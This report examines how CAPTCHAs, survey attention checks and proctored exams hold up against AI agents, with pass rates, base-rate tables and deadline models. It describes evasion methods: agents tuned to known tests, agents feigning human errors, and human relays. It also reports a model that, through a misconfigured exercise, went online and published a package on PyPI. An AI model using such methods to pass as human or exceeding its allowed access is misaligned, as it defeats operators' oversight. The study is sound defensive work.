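# Which task properties make human verification robust against capable AI agents

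## What a human check tests and how to measure its strength

A human check is any test or measurement used to decide whether a person or a program is doing a task. The best-known kind is the CAPTCHA, an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, usually a puzzle on a web page. Survey companies and examining bodies use other kinds, such as trick questions hidden in a questionnaire or a supervisor who watches a candidate through a webcam. Most of these checks were designed to catch simple scripts, or careless and dishonest people. They now also have to work against AI agents, which are AI models that see a screen or page and click, type and drag on it, step by step.

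Whether a check still works depends on what its operator wants to know, and that differs a good deal from one setting to another.

In March 2026 the link-sharing site Digg laid off all but a small core of its staff, only months into a relaunch. Its chief executive blamed the site's failure to win users from established rivals and an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts that had undermined its votes, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). Chowdhry reports in *Digg* that the site had banned tens of thousands of accounts, using its own tools and those of outside vendors. When an account signs up, a site in this position needs to know whether a person is present. Reddit, facing the same kind of spam, chose to check only that. It would make suspicious accounts "confirm humanness" without finding out who anybody was, and it had no plans to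 act against real people who post AI-written text, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

A researcher who runs a paid online experiment needs to know more than whether each participant is human. The participants come from a panel, a pool of registered people a company recruits for surveys and experiments, and the statistics treat every completed questionnaire as coming from a different person. Leib Litman, who studies such panels, found Facebook posts in which people buy and sell worker identification numbers. He told the Association for Psychological Science, in *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, that much of what looked like bot activity came from people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the money. A test that only checks for a human would let all of them through.

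A webcam leaves little doubt that a remote exam candidate is present, so the examiner needs to know whether the candidate worked unaided. The Law School Admission Council decided in early 2026 that it could no longer be sure enough of this remotely, and since August 2026 it has required almost all candidates for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, to sit it in a centre. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* reports that remote candidates made up about 40% of the total but the majority of "score holds", results that the council delays for security reasons. This alone does not show that remote candidates cheat more, because webcam supervision may simply turn up more oddities to investigate. The accountancy body ACCA made a similar change in March 2026, keeping remote exams only for countries where it has no exam centre. Its *FAQs on the limited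 availability of remote exams* attribute the change to concerns about security "as technology evolves". Neither body published a count of AI-assisted exams.

In practice, a person can pass a check for presence or distinctness without having worked unaided. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a large research panel, against 712,930 of the workers' submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for a study at least once. A presence check would have been right to pass these workers, who were real people, but it would not have shown whether they did the work themselves. The researchers who hired them seldom caught the AI use. In 60 cases where the instructions plainly forbade AI and a payment decision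 followed, all 60 workers were paid. The 1% could be too low, because most of these workers also used other AI services that the study did not cover. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly.

### The bargain behind the CAPTCHA

A CAPTCHA tests only whether a human is present. The web search company AltaVista put a distorted-text test on a form in 1997, but the name and the theory came from Carnegie Mellon University a few years later. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, lists the abuses the test was meant to prevent. Bots were signing up for thousands of free email accounts a minute. In 1999, an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science turned into a contest between voting programs written by students. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while no other school reached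 1,000. A CAPTCHA would have stopped the programs, but not a student voting repeatedly by hand.

Informally, a CAPTCHA is a program that can generate and grade tests that most people can pass and current programs cannot. The human half of the formal definition calls a test "(α, β)-human executable" if at least a share α of people pass it with a probability greater than β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, at least nine people in ten would pass more than 80% of the time. Only measurement can show whether a test meets this standard, and pass rates may be much lower for some groups, such as colour-blind people on a test that relies on colour.

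The machine side of the definition is modeled on cryptography. Nobody has proved that the usual ciphers are unbreakable, but cryptographers show that anyone who broke one could also solve a mathematical problem that experts have long failed to solve, such as factoring very large numbers. Von Ahn and colleagues use an unsolved AI problem in the same way. They call an AI problem hard if no current program answers its instances with probability at least δ within time τ, and if the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if any program that passes it with probability greater than η can serve as a component in a program that solves the hard problem.

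Yahoo's sign-up test at the time, for example, picked a word, distorted its image at random and asked the visitor to type it. To pass reliably, a program had to be able to read distorted text, which machine vision could not yet do well. Von Ahn and colleagues call this a "win-win situation" because either the test holds and the website can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem.

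The two wins go to different people, though. When a program breaks the test, AI research gains and the website loses its protection. The argument also doesn't imply that the problem will stay unsolved. According to the paper, no one can prove that a program will never pass, because the human brain passes and is, on a mechanistic view, a program. "Hard" describes expert opinion on a particular date, and many AI researchers already thought in 2003 that all such problems would eventually be solved.

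The paper's answer is that a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the few minutes someone spends taking it. An encrypted letter may need to stay secret for decades, but when a program learns to read distorted words, a website can switch to another problem, and the sign-ups it has already accepted are as trustworthy as before. This was a reasonable answer while each breakthrough produced a program for one kind of puzzle. But it depends on a steady supply of new problems that are easy for people, hard for programs, and possible for a computer to generate and grade automatically. General-purpose models have made such problems harder to find, because a single model can now attempt almost any puzzle, and several older types no longer stop the best models.

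The 2003 definition also assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the test works, except for the random choices made for each visitor. A test that drew its questions from a large secret book would not qualify, because someone who got hold of the book could pass without advancing AI. Many checks in use today fail this standard. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, shows the visitor no puzzle. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a script on the page obtains a short-lived token, the website's server sends the token to Google, and Google returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0, with values near 1.0 indicating a probable person. Scores of this kind use signals such as cursor paths, typing rhythm, device type and the reputation of the network address. A program that imitated all of these would not have solved any famous open problem, so the argument behind CAPTCHAs does not apply to reCAPTCHA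 v3, despite its name.

### How an AI agent works a page

An agent consists of a model and the software around it. The software takes a picture of the page and gives it to the model, often with the page's address and a list of its buttons and fields. The model picks one or a few actions, such as clicking, typing or dragging, based on this input, its goal and whatever it has kept from earlier steps. The software carries out the actions in a real browser, then takes a new picture and repeats the process. To set a slider to 7 in a questionnaire, the agent finds the slider in the picture, drags it, and checks where it landed in a new picture before clicking "Next".

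*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) models an agent's attempt at a check as a decision process under partial information. At step *t* the page is in state *s*ₜ, but the agent receives only a partial observation *o*ₜ. It keeps an internal workspace *x*ₜ, which it updates from the old workspace, the new observation and any reasoning it does. Then it acts, and the action moves the page to *s*ₜ₊₁.

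A check can exploit several weaknesses in how agents work. An agent that works from still pictures can miss what happens between them, and once the page changes, it loses anything it did not keep in its workspace. Each round takes time and costs money. An agent can also read the page correctly and still make the wrong movement. In one jigsaw-like puzzle that Liu and colleagues describe, the agent attended to the right area but never dragged a piece, and clicked "Submit" at the sixth step. An agent's clicks and keystrokes also leave a record, called process evidence, which can differ from a person's even when the answers do not. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports this for 13 of 30 tasks.

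These are facts about how people currently build agents, and builders can change them. Liu and colleagues ran the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, in three software frameworks on 135 puzzles. It solved six puzzles in one framework, two in another and none in the third. These counts are too small to rank the frameworks, but they are a reason to attribute any result to the model and its software together.

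### Pass rates, false rejections and base rates

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a check that succeed. A false rejection is a real person failing the check. The human–agent gap is the difference between people and agents on whatever the check measures. When it measures only passing, the gap is the human pass rate minus the agent pass rate. An attention check, for example, is a survey question with a known right answer, used to catch careless or automated respondents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of agents passed an attention check based on a video, so the gap is 81 percentage points and the false rejection rate is 2%.

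The gap between human and machine performance can also favor machines. Rijo cites a 2023 study of 1,400 people, by Searles, Tsudik and colleagues, in which automated solvers read distorted text correctly nearly every time, while people did so 50% to 84% of the time. A website that still used such a test would mostly block human customers.

The gap between people and agents also depends on how designers select the tasks. On the puzzles of Liu and colleagues, people passed 98.8% of the time and the best agent 5.9%. The team had kept a type of puzzle only if a strong, inexpensive model failed more than 70% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. This is a sensible way to build a CAPTCHA, but it means that the selection partly produced the gap. The result also describes agents built on models from late 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

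Testing a check on real people is the step that researchers most easily skip. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, put 12 AI-detection tests into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents, and to participants from seven online platforms. Only five of the tests were useful, meaning that fewer than 2% of the in-person participants failed each one and more than 40% of the commercial agents did. Almost every person and agent passed some of the others. More than 16% of the in-person participants failed the rest, and a researcher without that group would have mistaken those failures for a large number of bots.

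Even when a check has low error rates, the probability that a flagged respondent is an agent depends on the base rate, the share of agents among everyone who takes the check. Suppose 10,000 respondents take a check that flags 90% of agents and 2% of people, which are fairly generous assumptions.

| | 1% are agents | 50% are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| People flagged | 198 of 9,900 | 100 of 5,000 |
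| Share of flags that are agents | 31% | 98% |
| Share of agents among those who pass | 0.1% | 9% |

The check is the same in both columns. Where agents are rare, about two in three flagged respondents are human, so refusing to pay everyone with a flag would be unjust. Where agents are common, a flag is close to proof, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the respondent is human, because one in eleven accepted respondents is an agent.

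Real panels spread across this range. Zhang and colleagues counted respondents as suspect if they failed any of the five useful tests, which 2.4% of the in-person group did. On Prolific, 12 of 200 respondents failed. An all-human panel failing at the in-person rate would have produced about five, and the difference is small enough to be chance. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 41 of 100 failed, against an expected two or three. Some of the excess may be people, since respondents at home can paste text or look things up in ways that those sitting with a research assistant do not. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that fully autonomous agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. That estimate is consistent with the Prolific result but hard to reconcile with the weaker panels, unless many of the failures there come from people taking shortcuts.

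### Relay and binding

All of these rates assume that whoever takes the check also does the task. In a relay, a real person passes the check and an agent does the work, or the reverse. The operator can then end up with machine-made data even if the false rejection rate and the agent's pass rate are both low. Agents are also harder to catch when a person helps them. Zhang and colleagues flagged every run in which ChatGPT Atlas, a commercial agent, worked alone, but 67% of the runs in which a person helped it, though a flaw in the survey's design may account for part of the drop.

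The remedy is binding, the link between the person who was verified and the act that follows. Binding can be strong or weak regardless of how well the check tells people from agents. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* quotes Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, as saying that fingerprint and face unlocking "proves there's a person there or gets you pretty far". That is a fair description of the moment of unlocking, but a touch on a sensor at nine o'clock is no evidence of who, or what, writes the comments at ten. In a supervised exam room, the same person stays in view from the identity check to the last answer, so the binding lasts as long as the supervision does.

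### Four questions about any gap

When a study finds a gap between human and agent performance on a task, the result describes the agents tested at that time. An operator who wants to rely on that gap for verification needs to consider whether the check would still work against better models, attackers who adapt to it, attackers who hire humans to pass it, and many attempts.

The 2003 paper foresaw the danger of better models. A check that relies on something programs cannot yet do will eventually stop working, even if nobody knows when. Zhang and colleagues argue that their five useful tests are less vulnerable to this, because they detect differences in how agents work and do not assume that agents are less able. One of the five detects agents because they perform too well. Such differences may well persist as general capability improves, at least until someone tries to remove them.

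An adaptive attacker changes or trains an agent to pass one particular check. According to *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, most survey safeguards were designed to catch inattentive participants instead. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of adaptation by inviting independent experts to build agents that would evade detection. Six agents whose builders knew nothing of the survey's contents failed every time. One whose builder had full knowledge of the tests, and could practise on them, was never caught. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so using it would have lost money. The researchers recommend varying the tests so that attackers cannot anticipate them. That is sound for a survey, but it relies on secrecy, which von Ahn and colleagues ruled out. It protects a survey only while the tests stay unknown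 or evasion stays expensive.

A hired human can pass any check that measures only human ability, so only distinctness and binding help against this attack. The trade is organised. Rijo lists services that solve CAPTCHAs for about a dollar per thousand and keep human workers as a fallback. In 2025 the Law School Admission Council suspended online testing in mainland China because of companies there that promote cheating. Krinsky, in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, wrote that these companies claim to serve "virtually every standardized test".

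Even a low pass rate produces many successes if an agent can try often enough. An agent that passes 5.9% of the time would get about 59 accounts from a thousand tries at a sign-up page that doesn't limit attempts. The same pass rate would be of little use to a candidate who takes an exam once. Defenders can also use repetition by requiring several puzzles in a row, which widens any gap between people and programs but makes every honest visitor do more work.

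## Puzzles and questions meant to be easy for people and hard for machines

CAPTCHAs and many of the trick questions in surveys measure ability, so they work only as long as people and programs differ in that ability. As programs have improved, designers have usually responded by making the task harder or switching to a new one.

### From distorted text to logic puzzles

The first CAPTCHAs relied on people being better than machines at reading distorted text, an advantage that was never secure. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik published a method for breaking a visual CAPTCHA in 2003, the same year von Ahn and colleagues set out their definition, and neural networks later became better than people at reading distorted text.

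Websites then turned to photographs. ASIRRA, an early example, showed visitors pictures of cats and dogs. Google's reCAPTCHA showed them a grid of images and asked them to click every square containing, say, a fire hydrant. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past ASIRRA with classifiers trained on public image collections, and that larger vision models have since learned to interpret much busier scenes. Companies such as Arkose Labs moved on to logic puzzles, which required visitors to reason about objects as well as recognize them, for example by turning an object until it faced the right way or matching icons according to a rule.

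Wu and colleagues tested the same models on 20 types of puzzle, old and new, and found that what is hard for a machine can be quite different from what is hard for a person. Given two tries, three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL) read 92% to 96% of distorted English words but only 5% to 14% of distorted strings of random characters. Most people would hardly notice a difference between the two tasks. The models can probably use their knowledge of English to guess a distorted word, but that knowledge doesn't help with random strings. They picked the right square in about 80% of the photo grids but almost never managed to swap two misplaced tiles in a picture cut into nine.

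The team then trained a small, freely downloadable model on each type separately, as an adaptive attacker might. Training consistently raised its pass rates, which then ranged from 2.5% on types that combined physical interaction with several steps of reasoning to over 96% on simple types. A low score for an off-the-shelf model is therefore a poor predictor of how well a trained one can do.

### How the logic puzzles fell

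In May 2025 people still had a large lead over AI agents on logic puzzles. For *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 types, modeled on commercial CAPTCHAs. They drew or generated the images because the companies do not release theirs. They left out distorted text and plain image classification, which simple programs could already solve. People passed 93.3% of the time. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, passed 40.0%. Agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 25%, and one on GPT-4o reached 5.7%.

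Each agent attempted each puzzle type once, so a score of 40% probably means it solved eight of 20 puzzles. With so few attempts, the agent's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. This uncertainty doesn't change the finding that people outperform agents, but it does make the ranking of the agents unreliable.

Luo and colleagues also defined a puzzle's "reasoning depth" as the smallest number of separate steps (looking, planning, clicking or checking) needed to solve it. An instruction to click on a fox has a depth of two, because the solver finds the fox and then clicks it. Human annotators counted an average of 2.94 steps per puzzle, and models gave higher counts for the same puzzles. For a puzzle that requires clicking icons in a given order, a human annotator counted three steps, while o3 counted five because it treated memorizing the order and checking the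 page after each click as separate steps. The team concluded that agents overthink and split simple tasks into needlessly small steps.

By early 2026, people had lost their lead on some of these puzzles. Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested newer models with the vendors' default settings. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every instance of Select Animal. On Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two cells of a grid to complete a row, leading models passed 80% to 90% of the time. These figures are for single types of puzzle, while the 40% was an average over twenty, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement. But Bingo was in the 2025 collection, and it requires the mixture of seeing and reasoning that was supposed to keep programs out.

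Agents could solve Bingo because it breaks into short steps that they can check one at a time. One still picture contains everything the agent needs. Once the agent has read the grid correctly, only a limited number of swaps are possible, the rule determines which is right, and the answer takes a few clicks. Liu and colleagues argue that the same weakness affects any puzzle that requires only a small search among fixed options, such as matching icons, counting objects or choosing the result of a sum. A bigger grid or an extra rule would lengthen the search, adding little work for a program but a good deal for a person.

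Luo and colleagues blamed the failures of 2025 on the habit of splitting a task into tiny steps. That habit does no harm on a puzzle like this because, although slow, it is reliable when an agent can verify each step.

### Puzzles aimed at the weaknesses of agents

Liu and colleagues therefore looked for different kinds of tasks instead of making the same ones harder. They turned weaknesses that other researchers had reported in AI models into 27 families of puzzles, called Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. For 25 of the families, a program generates new puzzles together with their answers, so an attacker gains nothing by collecting old solutions. The other two, which use reflections and shadows, rely on hand-picked images.

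The families target five weaknesses. For each weakness, the table gives the team's example and the pass rates for people and for the best of six models.

| Weakness | Example | What the visitor does | People | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the structure of a scene | Mirror | Finds the reflections that do not match an object | 90% | 20% |
| Combining evidence over time | Structure From Motion | Picks the animations whose moving dots trace the same solid shape | 90% | 5% |
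| Getting an exact count | Hole Counting | Counts the holes in a set of shapes | 100% | 0% |
| Keeping intermediate results in memory | Box Folding | Picks the cube that a flat pattern would fold into | 100% | 20% |
| Turning a decision into the right movement | Static Jigsaw | Drags pieces into place | 100% | 60% |

The 20% and 60% figures each come from only five puzzles, so the 60% means Claude Opus 4.5 completed three jigsaws. Across all 27 families, people scored 98.8% and took about half a minute per puzzle. The best agent, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, scored 5.9%, or eight of 135 puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had solved Select Animal every time, scored 1.3%.

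Puzzles that involve motion held up best. In ten of the families, the decisive information appears only over time. In several of these, a shape is visible against visual noise only while it moves. In the main results, the six models succeeded in eight of their 900 attempts at these ten families. This is probably because the agents worked from still pictures, so much of the information never reached the model. A developer could give an agent a better view of movement without improving the model.

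This also explains why extra reasoning helped so little. More reasoning cannot recover something the agent has not seen, and it does not make a drag land in the right place. When the team ran Gemini 3 Flash at four levels of effort, its pass rate rose from 0.6% with minimal reasoning to 1.9%, 2.5% and finally 3.2%, while the average amount of reasoning grew from nothing to 18,500 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

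Liu and colleagues report a second finding that supports the same conclusion. On older puzzles, pass rates rose somewhat with the number of steps an agent took and fell with the amount of reasoning, but on the new puzzles they had almost no correlation with either. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Gemini 3 Flash, the model in this analysis, scored zero on about two-thirds of the new families, and a correlation is hard to detect when most of the scores are the same.

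Dragging stopped agents less reliably than motion did. Claude Opus 4.5 completed three of its five ordinary jigsaws, while the other five models completed none. None of the six could finish a jigsaw whose pieces were moving images. Agents could solve Bingo because they could easily check their work. Checking is harder in a puzzle that requires dragging, because an early misplaced piece limits what the agent can do later, but the agent can still look at the board after each move.

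Interaction does not account for all the failures, however. The team classifies ten of the 27 families as not depending on motion, memory or precise movement. A Hole Counting puzzle, for example, is a single picture with a number as its answer, yet none of the six models solved one. This looks like an ordinary vision error, the kind that successive models have corrected before, first with distorted text and then with photographs. GPT-5.2's successes fit this reading. Six of the eight came from these ten families, and the other two came from puzzles that also use still images. Eight is a small number, but it suggests that models will probably solve the still-image families first.

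The 98.8% human pass rate comes from 268 attempts by regular computer users with a background in computer science. The team also tested eight people without that background, from schoolchildren to a person over 80. They passed 85.2% of 216 attempts, and the oldest participant passed 66.7%. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but visitors to most websites resemble this group more than the first, and they would face a false rejection rate of around 15%. Seven of the eight passed more than 80% of the time, just short of the 2003 definition, which with α = 0.9 and β = 0.8 requires nine in ten people to do so. The largest motion puzzle also needs about 9 megabytes of images, which is a burden on a slow phone connection.

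### What a low pass rate says about the next model

The team's selection of puzzle families partly explains the low scores, mainly those of Gemini 3 Flash. The team kept a family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of 20 pilot puzzles and people solved all ten they were given.

The selection effect does not explain the whole result, because the other five models played no part in the filtering and failed just as badly. Most of the scores were also at or near zero, far below the 30% limit, so the families were not borderline cases that slipped through. The filter seems to have selected for weaknesses that models of late 2025 had in common. However, the evidence covers only one generation of models, tested with the same browser software. If they shared a weakness because developers had built them in similar ways, they may also lose it at about the same time.

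In another test, the team gave Gemini 3 Flash a short written hint for each family, which a stronger model had prepared with inside knowledge of how the puzzles worked. The average pass rate doubled, from 3.2% to 6.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from Red Dot, a timed clicking task, where a hint alone raised the pass rate from 15% to 100%. The model already had the necessary ability, but its low score had hidden it. Across the other 26 families the average stayed at about 2.8%, which is good evidence that those puzzles resist advice. Because the team changed only the instructions, the test doesn't show whether they also resist training, which Wu and colleagues had found very effective on older types.

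Results for individual puzzle families are also unstable. The paper gives two sets of scores for Gemini 3 Flash under what appear to be the same conditions. On a puzzle about counting moving circles, the model passed 5% of trials in one set and 20% in the other. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and an operator choosing a single family for a website would need many more.

Two reports from September 2026 concern much stronger models and suggest opposite conclusions. The first comes from a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was supposed to attack a fictional company without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the model tried to register an account on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and was stumped by a CAPTCHA that required picking the shape that did not match the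 others. According to a press account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the model went over the same images repeatedly, doubted its conclusions, and took so long that the puzzle expired and it had to start again. It also had trouble recognizing that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model did eventually register an account and publish its package.

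An agent that can solve Bingo should also be able to pick the odd one out among still images. The case suggests that a very capable model can still misjudge a simple picture, and that a short list of possible answers does not help an agent that cannot see which one is right. Such puzzles are also a limited barrier, because the exercises in Anthropic's report ran for between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which gives an agent time to fail a great many of them.

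The second report is less well documented. Schneier mentions unofficial accounts that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game by Neal Agarwal made of mock CAPTCHAs, but he writes that "it's hard to know what to believe right now." If the accounts are correct, Astra solved a long and varied series of visual puzzles that defeat some people. The game would make a poor human check in any case. One reader commented under Schneier's post that he could not get past level four, and another had worked out the rule for that level by trial and error.

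Neither episode yields a pass rate, and Mythos 5's struggle with one odd-one-out puzzle cannot show how often it would fail. The record of the logic puzzles is a more reliable guide. Some of them went from very difficult to easy for machines within a year of Luo and colleagues' measurements, so the 5.9% will probably rise too.

Liu and colleagues' procedure may stay useful to websites for longer than any of their 27 puzzle families. A designer can repeat the pilot test whenever a new model appears, drop the families it can solve and add others. This is the 2003 strategy of switching to a new problem, with a generator to supply the puzzles and a model to screen them. The procedure works only if the screening model is about as strong as the attacker's, which is hard to guarantee when an attacker can train a model for the purpose. It also needs a supply of tasks that people still find easy,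 and the 85% pass rate among people without a computing background suggests that designers have less room to make puzzles harder than the headline figure implies.

### Attention checks

In surveys, the gap in ability between people and machines had closed by 2025. A typical attention check tells the respondent to choose a particular answer or asks a simple logic question. Careless people fail these checks, but language models are very good at following written instructions exactly.

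Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested such questions on an AI agent. The agent ran on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and had no instructions for answering particular questions. Westwood repeated each main test 300 times, each time giving the agent a new invented identity with an age, income, education and home state. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

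At that level, using an attention check to screen out agents can be slightly worse than using no check. Suppose one respondent in ten is an agent, and people pass the check 95% of the time. If a researcher removes everyone who fails, the share of agents among the remaining respondents rises from 10% to about 10.5%, because the check rejects a larger share of people than of agents. It is still useful for its original purpose of finding careless people.

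The result does not depend on an expensive model. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small open models through a test survey 600 times on a single computer. The models passed the attention checks on both the text page and the image page in every run. The survey contained far fewer checks than Westwood's tests. Panda and colleagues also attribute part of the models' success to how ordinary survey pages are built, which a survey company could change. Neither study used a live panel, so neither shows how many agents are answering real surveys, a number that researchers dispute.

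Some researchers have tried asking respondents directly whether they are machines, or setting tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people. One question given to Westwood's agent told humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time, and most of the other models Westwood tried did the same. A question like this detects only machines that answer honestly about being machines.

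A test can also reverse the difficulty by asking something that a machine knows and most people do not, and treating a correct answer as suspicious. However, a program can pretend to know less than it does. When Westwood asked for the capitals of all 50 American states, agents posing as people with a postgraduate degree got 95.5% right, and agents posing as people who had not finished high school got 30.0%. The overall accuracy of 74.8% was still higher than real respondents would be likely to achieve, and Westwood notes that it could give such an agent away. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that one of their five useful tests caught agents by their excellent performance. A test of this type works against an agent that is simply trying to do well, but stops working once somebody instructs the agent to make plausible mistakes.

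Westwood also found a difference unrelated to ability. On a questionnaire that measures appetite for social disorder, the agent never endorsed two of the statements, probably because its developer had trained it to avoid socially undesirable answers. Its responses had a consistency score of 0.49, while researchers usually expect at least 0.7. Westwood could correct the behavior with a simple change to the agent's instructions, but left it in place to avoid tailoring the agent to the results.

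## Time limits and reaction times

An agent that can solve a puzzle may still take far longer than a person would, and a website or researcher can measure that without making the puzzle harder. A deadline rejects everyone who takes too long. A response-time test records how long each answer takes and compares the pattern with human patterns. An agent can beat a deadline just by being quick enough, but to pass a response-time test it has to be slow and uneven in the way that people are.

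### Where an agent's delay comes from

Most of an agent's delay at each step comes from the model, which has to process a picture of the page and write out its reasoning before the software can act. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents took up to ten times as long as people to respond in browser-based psychology experiments, mostly for this reason.

Models take in a page quickly but write their output one token at a time. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the pace at 20 to 50 milliseconds per token, so a step with 200 tokens of reasoning takes 4 to 10 seconds. In the puzzle tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 18,500 tokens on average at its highest reasoning setting, which would take 6 to 15 minutes at the same pace.

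People in those tests averaged 31.1 seconds per puzzle, with no time limit. High-reasoning agents took 16 to 77 minutes on a single complex puzzle. Liu and colleagues describe this delay as a second layer of defense because it makes attacks impractical.

These figures overstate how slow an agent has to be. Some of the measured time was spent queuing at the companies that host the models. GPT-5.2 sometimes took up to an hour on one step, which is part of the reason the team gave it only 135 of the 519 puzzles. An attacker running a model on private hardware would avoid the queues and could also reduce the model's reasoning. At its low setting, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only 5,300 tokens, and its pass rate was still more than half its rate at the highest setting, so it solved about twice as many puzzles per token.

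A deadline also stops an agent only while the model has to decide every step. A model can issue several actions at once, or write a short program that acts on the page in milliseconds. Either way, the model does its slow reasoning before the time limit matters. Gemini 3 Flash passed Red Dot, the timed clicking task, every time once it had a written hint, so it must already have been capable of the required speed.

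Deadlines are more reliable when every timed step shows something new that requires judgment, because a program written beforehand cannot replace the model. A fast pace alone is not enough. *Online Sustained-Attention Testing as an Adjunct Outcome Measure* describes a 90-second attention test for medical research that shows a new stimulus every second, each for a quarter of a second. An agent that needed four seconds per stimulus would miss most of them. But the test only requires telling targets from non-targets, and a simple program could do that at full speed if the two are easy to distinguish.

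### A worked deadline

The protection a deadline gives depends on how much the solving times of people and agents overlap. Suppose both follow a lognormal distribution, which has many short times and a long tail of slow ones. The share of attempts that finish by a deadline *D* is then

Φ((ln *D* − ln *m*) / σ),

where *m* is the median time, σ measures the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For people, let *m* be 27.4 seconds and σ be 0.5, which gives the average of 31 seconds that Liu and colleagues measured. A deadline of 62 seconds then lets 95% of people finish. For agents, let the median be ten minutes, which is faster than any of the times Liu and colleagues report for complex puzzles, and let σ be 0.8. Both spreads are assumptions.

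The last column of the table also assumes that the agent solves 80% of the puzzles with unlimited time, which is about the rate leading models achieved on Bingo, and that its fast attempts are as accurate as its slow ones.

| Agent's median time | Attempts finished within 62 seconds | Attempts finished in time and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 minute | 52% | 41% |
| 6 seconds | 99.8% | 80% |

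The slow agent beats the deadline only 0.2% of the time, but one ten times faster beats it 52% of the time. Another tenfold gain in speed makes the deadline irrelevant. The 0.2% figure depends heavily on the assumed spread of the agent's times because it describes the extreme tail of the distribution, while the 52% figure hardly depends on it because the deadline is almost the same as the faster agent's median time.

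Agents already differ widely in speed. In January and February 2026, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues had nine agents complete the same short survey 40 times each (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, 2026). The agents' median times ranged from 69 to 627 seconds.

Shortening the deadline would not solve the problem. The operator would have to set the limit at about 21 seconds for the one-minute agent to finish at most about one time in ten, and roughly 70% of people would miss that limit.

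A deadline also doesn't limit the number of attempts, and an attacker can run many at once. Even the ten-minute agent would finish in time about 23 times in 10,000 tries. When one CAPTCHA expired before Claude Mythos 5 had solved it, the model started again. Hired humans meet the deadline as easily as any other visitor. A very short limit might not leave time to send a puzzle to a distant worker and get the answer back, but it makes no difference if the worker uses the page directly.

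### Who misses a short deadline

Slower people would be overrepresented among the 5% who miss the deadline in this example. Under the same assumptions, people who need 1.5 times as long as the typical visitor would miss it 21% of the time, and people who need twice as long would miss it 40% of the time.

The 31-second average comes from regular computer users with a background in computer science. Even they averaged 120.8 seconds to match views of a wireframe object, 71.8 seconds to complete a jigsaw of moving pieces, and more than a minute on two other types. A 62-second limit would be too short for the average solver on four of the 27 types, so an operator would have to set a separate limit for each type. A time limit could only have lowered the pass rate of the oldest person tested, who already failed a third of the puzzles.

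Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people more than others, but they report no results for disabled participants. Someone who uses a screen magnifier or a pointing device other than a mouse can understand a puzzle and still spend most of the allowed time navigating the screen and entering the answer.

Slow connections use up time in the same way. The jigsaw of moving pieces loads about 77 megabits of images, so on a one-megabit-per-second connection the download alone would take longer than the 62 seconds. The site could start the clock after the images have loaded, but it would then rely on a report from the visitor's browser, which an attacker controls. Xu and colleagues keep the clock on the server and subtract the network delay, which they estimate from the exchange that opens the connection. This corrects for the visitor's distance from the server, but not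 for slow downloads of large files.

Examining bodies often give extra time to candidates who need it. A website that gave extra time on request, without asking for proof of need, would also give it to an agent.

### Too slow and too fast

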